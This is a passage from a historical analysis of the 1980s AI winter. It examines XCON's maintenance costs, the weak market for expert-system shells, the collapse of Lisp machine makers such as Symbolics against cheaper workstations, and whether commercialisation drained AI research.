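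Neumann also confirms that Digital expected about half of XCON's rules to change each year. With 6,200 rules and 250 working days a year, that comes to about 12 rule changes every working day. Wright (1993) cites an estimate from Digital that 40 to 50% of the program's product knowledge changed each year. If rules changed at the same rate, that would be 10 to 12 a day.

Each of the twelve small edits a day was harder than it looks. Unlike a conventional program, XCON did not list its steps in order. In each cycle, the software found every rule whose conditions held and applied one of them. To make sure that XCON filled the cabinets before it checked the cables, for example, programmers had to add conditions that switched whole groups of rules on and off. Neumann writes that over the years they had used a variety of tricks to force rules into the right order. Some rules also served more than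 one situation. An engineer who wanted to change a rule could not be sure of its original purpose, and a small mistake could upset the order in which other rules applied. Digital eventually designed a new language, RIME, and began rewriting the whole system in it.

The work also needed specialists. When Carnegie Mellon delivered the program in 1980, Digital gave it to engineers, most of whom had no expertise in AI and none of whom knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves. To avoid the same trouble with later systems, Digital set up a fourteen-week training course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that a system nobody updated would soon be obsolete.

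By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Haigh takes this figure from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, an article by members of the company's team. If all 59 had worked on XCON, each would have made about one rule change a week. They also maintained other systems, so the rate per person working on XCON was presumably higher, but the estimate still suggests that most of the effort went into working out what to change and checking that nothing else had broken.

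Even so, XCON was a good investment if the claimed savings are roughly right. If each of the 59 cost Digital $150,000 a year in pay and overheads, which is probably high for 1989, the total would be about $9 million, against a claimed saving of more than $40 million. The savings figures are Digital's own, and the company had a reason to overstate them because it sold computers to people who wanted to build expert systems. But XCON would have lost money only if the savings were overstated by at least a factor of four.

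Other companies had more trouble copying this result than the magazine articles implied. *Down Time* puts Digital's sales in the 1989 fiscal year at $12.74 billion, so the claimed saving was only about 0.3% of sales. Such savings grow with the number of orders, while the cost of upkeep depends mostly on how varied the products are and how often they change. A firm with equally varied products but a tenth of Digital's orders would have saved about $4 million a year and still needed roughly the same $9 million worth of staff. A firm with simpler products would have needed fewer rules, but it would also have had less need for an expert system.

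### Why empty shells sold badly

Senator argues that selling shells was never a viable business, because most of the cost of an expert system lay in acquiring and writing down the knowledge, and a shell contained none. Customers wanted a system that came with some knowledge of their work.

Prices from the time support Senator's point about cost. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990), the annual review in a trade newsletter, reports that most medium-sized tools cost between $5,000 and $8,000, perhaps a month or two of a skilled programmer's pay. The buyer still had to find a specialist willing to sit through months of interviews, a knowledge engineer to conduct them, and somebody to maintain the rules afterwards. A better shell could make this work only a little easier.

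Competition also drove down the prices of small tools. The best-selling one, VP-Expert, cost $249, often less, and had sold about 60,000 copies, many of them to schools. Most users of small tools were programmers or students who wanted to learn the technique or build something modest. Cutter estimated that income from small tools fell from $11 million in 1988 to $6.5 million in 1989.

Senator's explanation doesn't account for the failure of the early companies that sold ready-made expert systems. If customers wanted systems with the knowledge already inside, these companies should have prospered. Cutter named only one that was still trying, Syntelligence, which Peter Hart had helped to found. The others probably failed because much of the knowledge worth automating is specific to one firm. Two insurers that sell similar policies may disagree about which risks to accept, so neither would want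 the other's rules.

Customers would pay for the labour of building expert systems. Teknowledge and the Carnegie Group had become software houses that built them to order, and Texas Instruments was earning far more from consulting than from tools. This work could keep a company alive, but it was a much worse business than investors had imagined. A firm could sell another thousand copies of a program at almost no extra cost, but to sell another thousand days of knowledge engineering it had to hire more knowledge engineers, who were scarce and expensive.

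Buyers also wanted expert systems to work with the computers that already ran their businesses. Senator gives the example of an airline reservation, which several agents may handle over several days. An expert system on a separate workstation is of little use unless it can read and change the reservation in the airline's database. Cutter's figures show this preference in what customers bought. Income from tools that ran on mainframes, the large central computers shared by many users, doubled from $11 million in 1988 to $22 million in 1989. The company doing best was Aion, which sold versions of the same tool for mainframes and personal computers.

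### Hype, promises and threats

Haigh's account of the winter centres on a "bubble of hype" that governments helped to inflate. Companies set up AI groups and bought tools because they had read about XCON, then discovered that they had to hire new experts to maintain the software that was meant to automate expertise. The shortage of AI specialists had already driven up wages, and few firms could keep paying them. This fits the evidence from Digital well, since even Digital, which had the best-known success, had needed a year of outside help and its own training programme.

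Most of the demand for expert systems during the bubble, however, came from outside government. Cutter roughly estimated that manufacturers accounted for 34% of their use, defence and other government agencies for 24%, and finance for 18%. Public money mattered more for funding research and convincing companies that the subject was important.

Garvey argues that promises about what AI will do are essential to its funding, because they bring in money before anyone can check them, and that they tend to escalate. He cites the AI researcher Hans Moravec, who recalled that an earlier generation of researchers had promised DARPA too much and delivered much less. They felt they could not promise less in the next proposal than they had in the last, so they promised more. Eventually DARPA decided to teach some of them a lesson by cutting contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

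Garvey argues that by the late 1970s AI researchers had lost the credibility to make promises, so Feigenbaum used a threat instead. In 1981 he gave an invited speech in Tokyo praising the Fifth Generation project, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. The project had no plans for commercial products, let alone for dominating the world economy, but the warning helped set off a race in public spending. Britain's Alvey programme received $500 million and Europe's ESPRIT $1.5 billion over five years. At a conference on DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, one person said it was already a success because "We've got the money."

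This explains very well why spending ran so far ahead of what the programs could do, but it explains less well why the spending stopped when it did. Promises about AI went unmet in almost every year of the field's history, and funders tolerated that in most of those years. Garvey also sees a repeating cycle, with one bust in the 1970s and another at the end of the 1980s. If Haigh is right that the 1970s were not a winter, there had been only one bust by then, which is weak evidence for a general law about promises.

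Senator says a boom can end in disillusionment, when inflated expectations are not met, in a gradual return to realism, or in an "explosion", when the technology transforms the world as its supporters hoped. He puts expert systems under disillusionment, and blames researchers for letting their excitement override a careful analysis of what the technology could do. He also complains that people chose the technology first and looked for problems afterwards. In April 2011, Winston made a similar point to his audience about building a business around a technology.

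Senator suspects that researchers' attitude also did harm. In articles from the mid-1980s he detects an assumption that AI scientists were so scarce that they could choose among sponsors, and he thinks this probably put off some future sponsors. One of these articles, by Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) in *Expert Systems*, however, opens with a warning that the glamour of the words "expert systems" had encouraged "unrealistic expectations about the state of the art", and then offers guidelines for choosing suitable applications.

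That warning came a year before the market collapsed. McCarthy had published his cholera example in 1984, the year of the gloomy panel in Austin, and Lenat and colleagues had described brittleness in 1985. Researchers had been writing about the limits of expert systems for years by the late 1980s, so people who say the limits "became known" then can only mean that customers learned about them.

### Whether the technique failed

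The best evidence on what happened to the systems comes from Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*. Gill traced many of the commercial expert systems listed in a catalogue compiled in 1987, asking by telephone what had become of them. Between 1987 and 1992, most fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

The short lives of these systems are not clear evidence against the technology. Gill found that they generally resulted from managerial problems rather than a failure to meet technical or economic goals. Users had not accepted the system, its developers had left, the company had not managed to hand it over to the people who would maintain it, or priorities had changed.

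That classification slightly understates the technique's own faults. One reason a program falls out of use when its developer leaves is that nobody else can understand it, and Neumann's account of XCON shows how a large set of rules becomes that hard to follow. Digital kept XCON running by paying for staff and then for a new language. A company with one knowledge engineer and one expert system did not have that option when the engineer left for a better-paid job. Much ordinary software is abandoned in the same way, but it did not usually have half its contents change every year.

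XCON was also an unusually favourable case. Digital had complete technical descriptions of its parts, and experts could look at a configuration and say whether it was right. McDermott found that, with one exception, the program always had enough information at each step to tell an acceptable choice from a bad one, so it hardly ever had to undo its work. A medical program has none of these advantages to the same degree. Companies that used XCON to judge what expert systems could do for them were often generalizing from one of the easier problems.

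Feigenbaum's claim that a few hundred rules could match a professional was roughly true of subjects that did not change, but most of the subjects businesses cared about kept changing. With 480 configuration rules, XCON matched Digital's specialists on one model of computer, after some correction. It needed thousands of rules only because the company kept adding products.

The forecasts for the market were much further out. Gill cites a prediction that expert systems would be a $4 billion market, which turned out to be smaller by an order of magnitude. Cutter's review shows the same optimism on a smaller scale, because it compares its own forecasts for 1989 with its estimates of what vendors then sold:

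| Type of tool | Sold in 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Sold in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| Mainframe | 175 | 400 | 237 |
| Lisp-based | 900 | 1,100 | 970 |

Sales of medium-sized tools rose by 29% and sales of mainframe tools by 35%, both far below the forecast. The forecast for medium-sized tools was wrong partly because Cutter had overestimated 1988 sales, which it used as the baseline. But Cutter's forecasters followed the industry professionally and were predicting only a year ahead. A vendor that had hired staff based on such forecasts would have been in trouble even though its sales were growing.

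Adoption was patchy as well. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in use, many of which had cut the time for a task from days to hours or less. People seldom publish papers about their failures, so the survey is better evidence of what was possible than of what was typical. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, found that they made very little use of the technology and often used it only for routine jobs. Both findings could be true, because a technique that suits a small number of problems very well can produce hundreds of successes and still disappoint anyone who expected every office to use it.

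Much of the technology survived as part of something else. Senator notes that Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products as one feature among many. IntelliCorp, which made one of the leading shells, moved from expert systems to object-oriented programming, a way of organising software around the things it describes. Software Memories' *AI memories* judges this a better fit for the product. Cutter predicted in January 1990 that the term "expert systems" would be gone within the year, replaced by "knowledge-based systems". Usage did move in that direction, but more slowly than Cutter expected. Senator still counted four papers with "expert" in the title at a 1996 conference on applications of AI.

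Businesses kept buying programs that configured products, as XCON did, but fewer of these programs used XCON's rule-based method. Neumann concluded in 1988 that rules were the wrong basis for configuration programs and recommended starting from a structured description of all the permissible products. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, traces a line from rule-based configurators like XCON through programs built on such descriptions to mainstream configuration software. The survival of this kind of software therefore only partly vindicates expert systems.

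The limits of expert systems therefore explain why the market was so much smaller than investors expected, why shells in particular made poor products, and why so many systems fell out of use within a few years. They are also relevant to why progress towards general intelligence slowed, since nobody knew how to give a program common sense or get it to learn a specialist's job by itself, and more sales would not have changed that. Their effect on research funding is harder to establish. Senator says that disillusioned sponsors cut their funding, but he does not show that they did so because of these limits.

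The limits of expert systems also do not explain the timing of the crash, since the programs were just as brittle in 1983 as in 1987. Upkeep could explain some delay, because a company that built a system in 1984 would not have felt the full cost of maintaining it until two or three years later. But that should have caused a slow decline in software sales, and Cutter's estimates show sales rising. American tool vendors took in about $88 million in 1988 and $105 million in 1989, including consulting, and the newsletter declared that "the AI winter is over". It had an interest in good news, and its numbers were rough. But it also acknowledged the failures of 1987 and 1988, singling out the vendors of Lisp-based tools, who had discovered in those years that very few companies were going to want their products.

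## The view that cheaper computers destroyed the market for AI hardware

A fall in the price of computers might explain why the crash came when it did, which the faults of expert systems cannot. On this view, the collapse around 1987 was mainly an event in the computer industry. Customers switched from Lisp machines to ordinary workstations, which had become able to run Lisp well enough and cost much less.

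Much of the detail comes from two studies by MIT students. For *Symbolics, Inc*, Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues interviewed founders and employees of Symbolics, the market leader. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, Phillips (1999) compared thirteen AI companies of the 1980s. Winston supervised Phillips's thesis and gave interviews for both studies, so neither is fully independent of his views about business.

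### What the special hardware did

In the 1970s, MIT's AI researchers shared large computers such as Digital's PDP-10. Lisp stores nearly everything, including programs, as lists. Each link in a list is a pair of pointers, one to an item and one to the next link. The PDP-10 packed each pair into a 36-bit word. That left 18 bits for each pointer, so a program could refer to only about 262,000 (2^18) places in memory. A big expert system could need several times as many.

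Lisp also lets the same variable hold a number and later a list. Before adding two values, an ordinary computer had to run extra instructions to check that both were numbers. Tom Knight, who designed MIT's Lisp machine with Richard Greenblatt, labeled every item of data with its type. In the early version, the label took up 4 of every 32 bits, and the circuits could check these bits while adding. Programs also took up less memory because the machine's instructions suited Lisp. Graylin and colleagues reproduce a comparison from Knight's thesis, in which a short factorial program took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on Knight's machine.

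Each Lisp machine served one person at a time and came with windows, a mouse and unusually good programming tools. A programmer could stop a program halfway through, correct it and let it continue. Russell Noftsker, the first chief executive of Symbolics, said that all this made a Lisp programmer ten times as productive. That was a seller's estimate, but a much smaller gain would have justified the price. If a programmer cost $80,000 a year in pay and overheads, a $100,000 machine that lasted four years would have paid for itself by making the programmer about a third more productive.

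The advantage was narrow, however. Noftsker conceded that a well-written database ran faster on an ordinary VAX than on a Symbolics machine.

### How ordinary workstations caught up

Makers of specialised computers depend on their machines being much faster than general-purpose ones, and that lead shrinks quickly. Phillips cites the rule of thumb that general-purpose chips double in speed every eighteen months. At that rate, a specialised machine that starts out five times as fast and doesn't improve loses its lead in about three and a half years. Its makers can keep improving it, but they have to pay for each new design out of a few thousand sales, while makers of general-purpose chips can spread the cost over far more. Delays shrink the lead further. Symbolics delivered its single-chip processor about two years late, long enough at that rate for its rivals' chips to become two and a half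 times as fast.

Sun and Apollo, two makers of general-purpose workstations, still needed a good version of Lisp, and former Symbolics programmers helped to supply it. Symbolics had laid them off in 1983 to save money, while they were working on a Lisp for other companies' computers. They helped to found Lucid, which sold its Lisp through Sun, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and other hardware makers.

Horton (1988), in *Re*, a post to the online discussion network Usenet, copied out much of an article by Glenn Zorpette about the state of the market that spring. Zorpette wrote that the best Lisp machines still outperformed workstations but cost far more. Prices had moved as follows:

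| Machine | Year | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp Machines Inc.'s first model | About 1981 | $100,000 | Phillips |
| Texas Instruments Explorer (Lisp machine) | 1984 | $40,000 | Horton |
| Xerox 1186 (Lisp machine) | 1985 | $15,865 | Phillips |
| Symbolics 3600 series | 1988 | $36,000 to $125,000 | Graylin and colleagues |
| Texas Instruments microExplorer (Lisp machine) | 1988 | $15,000 to $25,000 | Horton |
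| Sun workstation | 1988 | From $14,000 | Graylin and colleagues |

Lisp machines were getting cheaper too. The microExplorer was about two and a half times as fast as the 1984 Explorer and cost roughly half as much, so buyers got four to seven times as much speed per dollar. That improvement was close to the pace of general-purpose chips. Texas Instruments achieved it by putting a Lisp processor on a board inside an Apple Macintosh and relying on Apple's mass-produced computer for everything else.

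The difference in price mattered less to people who wrote Lisp all day than to those who only wanted to run a finished program. The cheapest Symbolics machine cost $5,500 a year more than the cheapest Sun when the price was spread over four years. If it made a programmer who cost $80,000 a year 7% more productive, it was the better buy. But an insurer that put an expert system on a hundred desks would have paid an extra $2.2 million for Symbolics machines, and its clerks would have had no use for the programming tools.

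Winston similarly told Graylin and colleagues that Symbolics had ignored the market for machines that ran finished AI programs and was "doomed" from the start. He thought it would probably have run into serious trouble even if the rest of the AI industry had not crashed.

Lisp machine manufacturers were also running out of customers. The industry analyst Harvey Newquist estimated in 1988 that the world had about 7,000 Lisp machines, and suspected that it had fewer experienced Lisp programmers. Once most potential buyers own a durable product, sales can fall sharply even without a rival. If 7,000 people need a machine and each keeps it for five years, manufacturers might sell 3,000 a year while people are buying their first, but only 1,400 a year once everyone has one. Cheap workstations made this worse, because some people who would have replaced an old Lisp machine with a new one bought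 a Sun instead.

### Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc.

People from MIT's AI laboratory founded both companies in 1980. Symbolics grew much faster. It went public in November 1984 and had 58% of a $200 million market in 1986, by Phillips's figures. In January 1986 it agreed to rent 228,000 square feet of new space in California to replace 95,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chatsworth Firm Signs Lease for $23 Million* (1986).

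Its sales fell almost at once. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from Graylin and colleagues. The company's financial year ended around the end of June.

| Financial year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

The crash hit Symbolics slightly before 1987, the date usually given. The trade news service Tech Monitor reported that the company lost $18.1 million, after special charges, in the first quarter of its 1987 financial year, which was the summer of 1986. It then laid off 160 people, or 17% of its staff. At the start of 1988 it had about 730 employees and announced it would cut another 10%, according to a later Tech Monitor report. The board also forced out Noftsker and the company's president, Brian Sear, who had been fighting over whether to concentrate on software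 or on new machines.

The best-known figures come from May 1988. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online history, cites a Los Angeles Times report that Symbolics laid off 225 of its 640 workers after losing $24.8 million in nine months on revenue of $65.2 million. The staff number fits, since 730 less 10% is about 657. The revenue also fits, because it leaves $15.9 million for the last quarter, and sales were falling that year.

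The nine-month loss is less certain. Zorpette's article gives losses of $4.5 million and $2.7 million for the first two quarters, and KubeDojo gives $4.9 million for the third, which makes only $12.1 million. However, Tech Monitor had reported that the second quarter would include a "substantial charge" for layoffs and unneeded space and equipment. The numbers agree if Zorpette's second-quarter figure left out a charge of nearly $13 million. In that case, about half of the nine-month loss came from shrinking a company that had expanded too far.

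Symbolics briefly returned to profit, but it was still paying for offices it couldn't sublet, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. A filing by Symbolics (1996) reports a transfer of assets in May 1996.

Lisp Machines Inc. is a weaker example of the harm done by cheap workstations, because other makers of Lisp machines had done much of the damage before Sun became a serious threat. The company had built only 23 machines by the end of 1983, all by hand, and had not made a profit since 1980. Texas Instruments, which owned a quarter of the company, grew tired of its manufacturing problems, licensed its design and became a competitor. Texas Instruments sold 400 Lisp machines to another MIT laboratory at prices that neither Symbolics nor Lisp Machines Inc. could match. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987, after taking about $40 million from investors.

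Graylin and colleagues blame bad management for most of what happened to Symbolics, and they have plenty of evidence. In 1987 the company spent twice the industry average on research and development. It built its own monitors because its engineers didn't like anyone else's. The cuts that investors finally forced on it delayed the single-chip processor and ended a project with Intel to run Lisp programs on ordinary personal computers, which were probably the two projects it most needed.

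But Texas Instruments and Xerox also gave up, even though they had other businesses to fall back on and managers with far more industrial experience. Xerox moved its AI business into a new company in 1988 and closed it a year later. Texas Instruments stopped selling the Explorer in 1991. Better managers might have kept Symbolics alive as a software company, but they could hardly have saved the Lisp machine.

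### Why cheap computers did not rescue the software firms

If cheaper computers were the whole explanation, companies selling AI software should have done well. Palladian, for example, charged $95,000 for a program that advised companies on investments, and the customer also needed a Lisp machine. The total was $195,000 with a $100,000 Lisp machine, but would have been $109,000 with a $14,000 workstation. Palladian moved the program to Apollo workstations in March 1987, but by August its revenue was running at an estimated $1 million to $2 million a year, and it closed in 1989.

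The firms that sold Lisp for ordinary computers are an even better test, since they should have picked up the customers Symbolics lost. Lucid's revenue never rose above $5 million a year, while Symbolics' annual product sales fell by $46 million in two years. Lucid could have gained many users without earning much, because a copy of Lisp cost far less than a Lisp machine. But Lucid's partners, the workstation makers, could see how many copies they were selling, and lost interest because the market wasn't growing. Gold Hill, which sold a Lisp for personal computers, had shipped more than 6,000 copies by 1986, mostly for teaching and small projects. It shrank from 85 employees at its peak to 21, and in March 1990 it laid off 11 of those.

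Many customers were evidently leaving Lisp altogether. Teknowledge announced at the end of 1985 that it would rewrite its tools in C, which ran on almost any computer, and others followed. Tech Monitor called this rush to C a "body blow" to Symbolics. The timing supports that, since Teknowledge made its announcement before Symbolics began to lose money. Few companies had staff who knew Lisp, so Lisp programs were hard to maintain or connect to other systems. Price alone would not have driven customers away, because Xerox was already selling a slow Lisp machine for $9,995 in 1985, less than the cheapest Sun cost three years later.

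Cheap hardware also lowered the price customers would pay for software. Palladian launched a program for planning factory operations in 1987 at $136,000 a copy. The Carnegie Group bought the rights for $30,000 later that year, moved the program to the personal computer, and by 1990 was charging $4,000 a copy. It would have needed 34 times as many customers to earn as much revenue as at the original price. Moving to cheaper machines made sense only for a program that thousands of people wanted, and few expert systems were in such demand.

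Teknowledge was the first of the leading expert-system companies to switch to C, but it still lost $10 million in 1988 on sales of $14 million. Neuron Data, which had written its shell in C from the beginning, did much better and eventually had more than 10,000 licensees. By the late 1980s, AI tools apparently had to run on ordinary computers to sell, but that was not enough. Most of the other obstacles made shells a poor business on any computer.

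Some firms failed for reasons unrelated to AI or computers. Applied Expert Systems sold financial-planning software that ran on Xerox Lisp machines, and its main customer was the insurer Travelers. When Congress changed the tax laws, Travelers stopped creating tax shelters and dropped the product. By Phillips's account, Applied Expert Systems' revenue fell from $8 million or $9 million to $2 million in a day.

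Hardware also declined before software. Symbolics was losing money by the summer of 1986, while IntelliCorp, which sold expert-system shells, made a profit of almost $1 million in 1989. The trade newsletter published by Cutter also reported that sales of AI tools rose that year. Cheaper computers can explain why the hardware market fell first and fastest, but they explain much less about what happened to the software companies, and mainly to those that had tied their products to Lisp.

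Hendler (2008), in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, asked whether AI was heading for another winter and answered, "Not if we take action now." This answer is more plausible if a winter needs several things to go wrong together. Nobody in AI could have stopped ordinary computers from getting faster. But if expert systems had been easier to build and maintain, the same fall in prices would probably have brought the software firms more customers. The hardware firms could still have failed, but few people outside the computer industry would have called their failure an AI winter.

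### Whether cheap computers could have reduced research money

Cheaper computers made AI research less expensive. A laboratory could buy seven Suns in 1988 for the price of one Lisp machine in 1981. Sponsors could therefore have spent less on equipment without funding less research, which may explain a small part of any fall in AI budgets. Cheaper equipment can't explain why programmes ended or researchers lost their grants.

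Public money affected the hardware market more clearly than the market affected public money. Noftsker recalled that researchers had bought many Symbolics machines with money from "Star Wars", the American missile defence programme. These customers cared little about cost, which helped Symbolics ignore its prices for years. Graylin and colleagues link part of its fall in sales to the end of Star Wars, but the programme ran until 1993, so at most a slowdown in orders could have hurt Symbolics in 1987. Phillips says that cuts at DARPA in the late 1980s also hurt AI firms, because the agency's research money had made up a large share of their market. Those cuts could have deepened the crash, but Symbolics was already in trouble in 1986.

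A spectacular business failure might still have turned sponsors against all of AI, as Schank had predicted in Austin, but DARPA's management gave different reasons for its cuts. According to KubeDojo, Jack Schwartz, who ran the agency's computing office when it cut AI, thought the field was promising but not ripe. He thought computers were still too weak for it and existing methods did not scale to larger problems.

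## Did early commercialisation draw people and attention away from research?

Winston's complaint about business could hold even if the companies had succeeded. If commerce distracted the field, a thriving Symbolics would have done as much harm as a bankrupt one, and perhaps more, because it would have kept the people it hired. Testing the complaint means asking whether researchers left the universities and whether those who stayed chose problems that would sell. A separate question is whether the companies' failures did further damage by turning funders against the whole field.

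### What MIT's AI laboratory lost

By 1980 the laboratory had built about thirty Lisp machines. According to Phillips, fifteen to twenty people at MIT were spending most of their time on them, and Xerox, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford wanted machines too. MIT did not intend to make computers for other laboratories, so the people who had built the Lisp machines decided to start a company.

The project led to two companies, Lisp Machines Inc. and Symbolics. Greenblatt wanted a firm with no outside investors and himself as chief executive. Dan Weinreb, a Symbolics founder who had worked at the laboratory earlier, writes in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that the others on the project doubted Greenblatt could run a company. Greenblatt started Lisp Machines Inc., while Noftsker, a former administrator of the laboratory, raised money from investors and started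 Symbolics.

Richard Stallman, a programmer who later founded the free software movement, stayed behind and considered the split a catastrophe. In a talk copied into the online discussion *Fascinating interview by Richard Stallman on Russia TV*, he said that companies had hired "essentially all the competent programmers except for me" and that commercialism had destroyed the laboratory.

Weinreb, a founder of Symbolics, replied that the company took only four full-time people and one half-time person from the MIT AI laboratory, while Phillips puts the number at fourteen. Weinreb's list of twenty founders suggests how the counts could differ so much. Besides those five, it includes four people from other parts of MIT and two, including Weinreb, who had left the laboratory for other jobs before Symbolics existed. Adding Noftsker makes twelve, so a loose count of people with MIT connections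 comes close to fourteen. The list also leaves out anyone who joined later.

*On the Origin of Emacs in 1976* records that David Moon, the half-time recruit, called Weinreb's account "All true, so far as I can remember". Moon and Weinreb both had reason to play down the damage, and Stallman was angry enough to exaggerate it. But Weinreb gave names, so other people can check the count.

By any of these counts, the laboratory mainly lost people who built and programmed its computers. The five from the laboratory were known for hardware and programming tools, not for theories of vision or language. If most of the recruits came from the fifteen to twenty people developing Lisp machines, that project lost at least a quarter of its people and possibly nearly all of them.

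Their departure still hurt research, because everyone else depended on their software. Under MIT's licence, each company owned the improvements it made. According to Stallman, Symbolics let the laboratory use its version of the system but not copy the new features into MIT's version. Stallman, one of the laboratory's best remaining programmers, then spent about two years writing equivalents of features that already existed. Weinreb says Stallman copied only a small fraction of what Symbolics developed.

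Researchers got more machines in return. Weinreb recalls fifteen people at the laboratory sharing one computer with two megabytes of memory. Phillips estimates that Symbolics later built between 1,000 and 2,000 machines in its 3600 series, which it had originally designed for research laboratories. MIT could not have supplied nearly that many. Weinreb also argued that a single company, run the way Stallman wanted, would have taken the same people from the laboratory.

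### Professors with companies

MIT was not unusual. Phillips's company histories show how many of the best-known American researchers had a stake in a business:

| Company | Founded | Researchers among the founders |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 1980 | Tom Knight and others from MIT |
| Lisp Machines Inc. | 1980 | Richard Greenblatt of MIT |
| IntelliGenetics (later IntelliCorp) | 1980 | Edward Feigenbaum and three others from Stanford |
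| Teknowledge | 1981 | About twenty Stanford researchers, including Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat |
| Carnegie Group | 1983 | Raj Reddy, Jaime Carbonell, Mark Fox and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon |
| Applied Expert Systems | 1983 | Randall Davis of MIT |
| Ascent Technology | 1986 | Patrick Winston and three others from MIT |

Researchers who founded companies did not usually leave their universities. Feigenbaum remained a professor at Stanford. Davis was technical adviser to Applied Expert Systems, where he trained staff, helped with hiring and met clients. He was still at MIT when Phillips interviewed him in 1998. Winston brought in DARPA contracts and technical recruits for Ascent while directing the AI laboratory. He also advised Gold Hill and wrote the tutorial software for its Lisp. Knight did go to Symbolics, but he was back at the laboratory by 1999.

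Some people did leave research. Frederick Hayes-Roth, another founder of Teknowledge, was running the company in 1993. Lenat went to the industrial consortium MCC, but he went to build Cyc, which was very far from a saleable product.

Part-time work at companies also took time away from research. If each of Teknowledge's twenty founders had given the company one day a week, Stanford would have lost the equivalent of four full-time researchers. That is a serious loss for one university, but it is hard to see how losses of this size could have held back the whole field for twenty years. The founders may also have been distracted from research on the other four days, a loss that records of their hours would not include.

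The companies probably had more effect on people without permanent posts. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the job market in 1984 offered "lucrative employment for anyone who could claim a few months of AI experience". Haigh gives no salaries, and Phillips says only that Lisp programmers were expensive. The most specific reward she mentions is a Porsche. Howard Cannon, one of the five recruits from the MIT laboratory, received it after he got three prototype machines working when Symbolics needed them to raise money.

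Symbolics had 300 employees at the beginning of 1984 and, judging by its layoffs in 1986, later grew to about 940. Lisp Machines Inc. reached 170. Most of these people made, sold or supported products, so the totals greatly overstate the loss to research. But a student who took such a job instead of finishing a doctorate might never have returned. The loss of these students is a better possible explanation than a few professors' consulting for Winston's claim that the field never recovered, but neither Haigh nor Phillips counted them.

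In his later column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh found no sign that established professors left AI in large numbers after the crash. This is limited evidence against Winston, because it does not show whether they had gone to companies during the boom. It does suggest that universities kept most of their AI staff through the 1990s. The pool of possible recruits had also grown. American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, up from 2,388 ten years earlier.

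### What Phillips's thesis shows

Phillips asked why the companies had failed, whereas Winston asked what they had done to research. She interviewed more than twenty founders, engineers, advisers and journalists, searched news archives, and relied heavily on Harvey Newquist's book *The Brain Makers*.

She blamed inexperienced managers with academic habits, confusion between selling products and selling consulting, a poor understanding of customers, and a failure to restrain expectations. Professors knew how to win a DARPA contract and deliver a working demonstration, but a business had to deliver something that ordinary staff could install and maintain, and customers did not care how advanced it was. Her evidence therefore shows more clearly that academic research harmed business than the reverse.

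One of Phillips's comparisons supports this. Inference was the only one of the four leading expert-system companies without strong ties to MIT, Stanford or Carnegie Mellon. It had trouble getting DARPA work, so it looked for private customers such as American Express. She thinks these customers helped it when government funding dried up. But all four companies still existed in some form in the late 1990s, so the advantage cannot have been enormous.

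In her thesis, Phillips also gives a different explanation for why researchers went into business. She writes that DARPA's support for AI had begun to fall in the late 1970s and that the agency had switched from funding institutions and individuals to funding specific projects, so researchers turned to industry to continue their work. Her source for the switch is a 1998 interview with Winston. If what he said then was right, worsening conditions for research partly caused the move into business, and some of the people who went would have left research anyway.

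Winston supervised Phillips's thesis and could have influenced it. The thesis presents his company, Ascent, as one of four newer companies that had avoided the mistakes of the 1980s. His influence would probably have made Phillips kinder to Ascent, rather than to his opinion that business had distracted the field. She did not test that opinion.

### Whether researchers chose problems that would sell

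Before most AI companies existed, researchers were already worrying that applications would draw people and attention away from research. *AI in the 80s* (1978), a set of private notes on a meeting, records Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute saying that good applications already existed and that more would come. He thought the field needed special projects to support non-applied research, such as work on chess and automatic programming.

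By 1984 there was much more money in applications. That September, McCarthy wrote in a draft memo, *Basic research in AI committee* (1984), that almost all of the companies' new effort went into applying AI technology "as is". He thought that few, if any, were doing basic science to support it. The memo is good evidence of what people did once companies hired them. It doesn't show that university researchers were neglecting basic questions, though McCarthy evidently thought those questions needed more support.

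If business had changed what academics worked on, papers about applications should have become more common at the main conference as the boom grew. Senator went through the programmes, and found these numbers:

| Conference | Papers on applications | How he identified them |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI 1982 | 23 | Described an application |
| AAAI 1983 | 19 | Filed under expert systems |
| AAAI 1984 | 6 | Filed under expert systems |
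| AAAI 1986 | 18 | Classed as applications within a new engineering track |
| Innovative Applications of AI 1989 | 30 | All papers, since only systems in actual use were eligible |
| Innovative Applications of AI 1996 | 18 | Same rule |

The AAAI figures do not rise steadily, and the lowest is from 1984, when companies were hiring fastest. The comparison is rough, because the organisers kept changing their categories and Senator does not give yearly paper totals. Still, a research programme that business had taken over would probably look different. By 1987 AAAI had no applications category, and from 1989 deployed systems had a separate conference.

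The trade-show atmosphere at AAAI, which Haigh says was noticeable by 1984, came mostly from exhibits, tutorials and the people who attended them. According to the transcript by McDermott and colleagues, Drew McDermott opened the Austin panel by mentioning "all the commercial hustle and bustle around AI", but he was describing activity around the researchers. Such activity can distract people without changing which papers referees accept.

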